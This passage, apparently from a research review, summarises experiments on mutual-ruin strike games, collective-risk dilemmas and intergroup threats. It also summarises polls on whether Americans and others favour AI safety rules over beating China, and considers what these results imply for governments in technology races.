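When players started equal and could see each other's rockets, no one ever struck if doing so would have ruined both. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so the threat of mutual ruin remained and neither attacked. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead and the restraint mostly disappeared. The stronger player struck at once in nine of them.

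When players couldn't see each other's rockets, any strike might ruin both players, and strikes became rare. There were three, and each ruined both players. One student who struck said afterwards that it had been a mistake. Abbink and colleagues found that hiding the rockets did not reduce how many the players bought.

In the game with a head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs moved at least one and a half rockets apart. This may not mean that close rivals are the most dangerous, because every pair began half a rocket apart and nine of the strikes came in the first round, before the gap could change.

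These results support the view that the prospect of a shared disaster can restrain people who fear each other, at least when they know a strike will cause one. They don't test the kind of gamble involved in a technology race. The disaster followed from a deliberate attack, people who could see the rockets knew whether an attack would cause it, and holding back did not mean losing a prize. A government deciding whether to deploy a risky weapon, by contrast, expects to gain something if all goes well.

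### Groups that face a common danger

In another type of experiment, a group tries to prevent a shared disaster. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes a version run in Spain, in which six people each received 100 points a day for 28 days. If the group spent at least 300 points on prevention that day, everyone kept their remaining points; otherwise, they might all lose the day's earnings.

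Manfred Milinski and colleagues, who introduced the game in 2008, varied the chance that players would lose everything if their group missed its target. At 90%, half the groups reached the target. At 50%, only one in ten did, and at 10%, none did. Players therefore showed more restraint when the shared risk was higher, though many groups failed even at 90%. The players were tempted to let others pay, but they had no rival to beat.

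A rival can also change how people respond to the same danger. Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, had groups face a repeated risk of losing their earnings, which they could prevent by cooperating enough. The researchers told some groups that the threat was competition from another group and told others that it was a harsh environment. The groups that believed they were competing cooperated more. Their extra effort went to their own side, so the finding suggests why a leader who wants sacrifices might prefer to talk about a foreign rival than about an accident.

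Danger can also make groups more aggressive. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* describes contests in which one group could attack another. Aggression was higher when the attackers risked losing their resources to chance. In the second experiment, which had 252 participants, this risk averaged 40%, applied only to the attackers, and decreased by five percentage points with each victory. The attackers therefore had a reason to fight, because winning reduced the danger they faced, whereas competing to win a technology race makes the shared disaster more likely.

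### What voters say about racing China

Polls ask people about actual rivals, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When pollsters ask only about leadership in AI, most Americans want the United States to lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports this from a nationally representative survey. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, only 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

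Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar preference in a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on how AI companies use artists' work.

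Someone may want their country to lead a technology race without accepting every risk to do so. In a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans reported by TIME, most preferred a middle course of continued AI development with guardrails, and 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. People can therefore support caution at home while being quite suspicious of rival states.

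Chinese respondents also want AI to be regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. An experiment in the survey tested which kinds of regulation people prefer, but it did not vary what they heard about foreign competition.

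*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 GovAI report, describes an American study in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave people different messages about an AI arms race between the United States and China. One urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned of war, and a third appealed to common humanity. People then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even if that made the race worse, and cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they mildly agreed with both, and the messages did little to change their answers. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning of an arms race has to explain the trade-off between such policies.

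None of these surveys isolates the effect of hostility. Even in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the rival was always China, and the messages differed in their recommendations and the dangers they described as well as in tone. The polls also don't state a probability of disaster, so they can't show how much risk people would accept. A voter who chooses stricter rules may be thinking of jobs, copyright or privacy rather than catastrophe. A survey could isolate the effect of hostility by telling some people that the competitor is Britain and others that it is China, keeping the technology and its danger the same, and asking everyone for the highest risk they would accept.

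### From players to governments

We can infer little about governments from the percentages in these games. A player who risks a £2 prize might be much more careful with millions of lives, or a minister might be less careful because other people would bear most of the harm. People's tendency to respond to what the other side does probably carries over better. Governments face the same incentive to match a rival, as the United States did when it resumed nuclear testing after the Soviet Union in 1961.

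Most of the players also decided alone. A government decides through advisers, ministries and armed forces, which might prevent a rash choice or push for one. Chester Insko and other psychologists have found that groups who decide together cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma than individuals do, partly because they trust other groups less. If that holds for cabinets, experiments on individuals overestimate how much rival states cooperate.

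Other differences make the experiments look too pessimistic. The racing companies could not talk, sign an agreement or expect to meet again. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied a bargaining game between a rising power and a declining one. Communication and repeated dealings both made war less likely, and the declining power fought less often when the coming shift in power was smaller.

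Players in the online race could see their exact risk of a setback on the screen in every round, and had to pass a test on the rules before starting. Governments don't know their exact risk, and each may suspect the other of choosing an estimate that suits its own interests. The model by Roussel and colleagues showed that disagreement about the danger can be enough to start a race.
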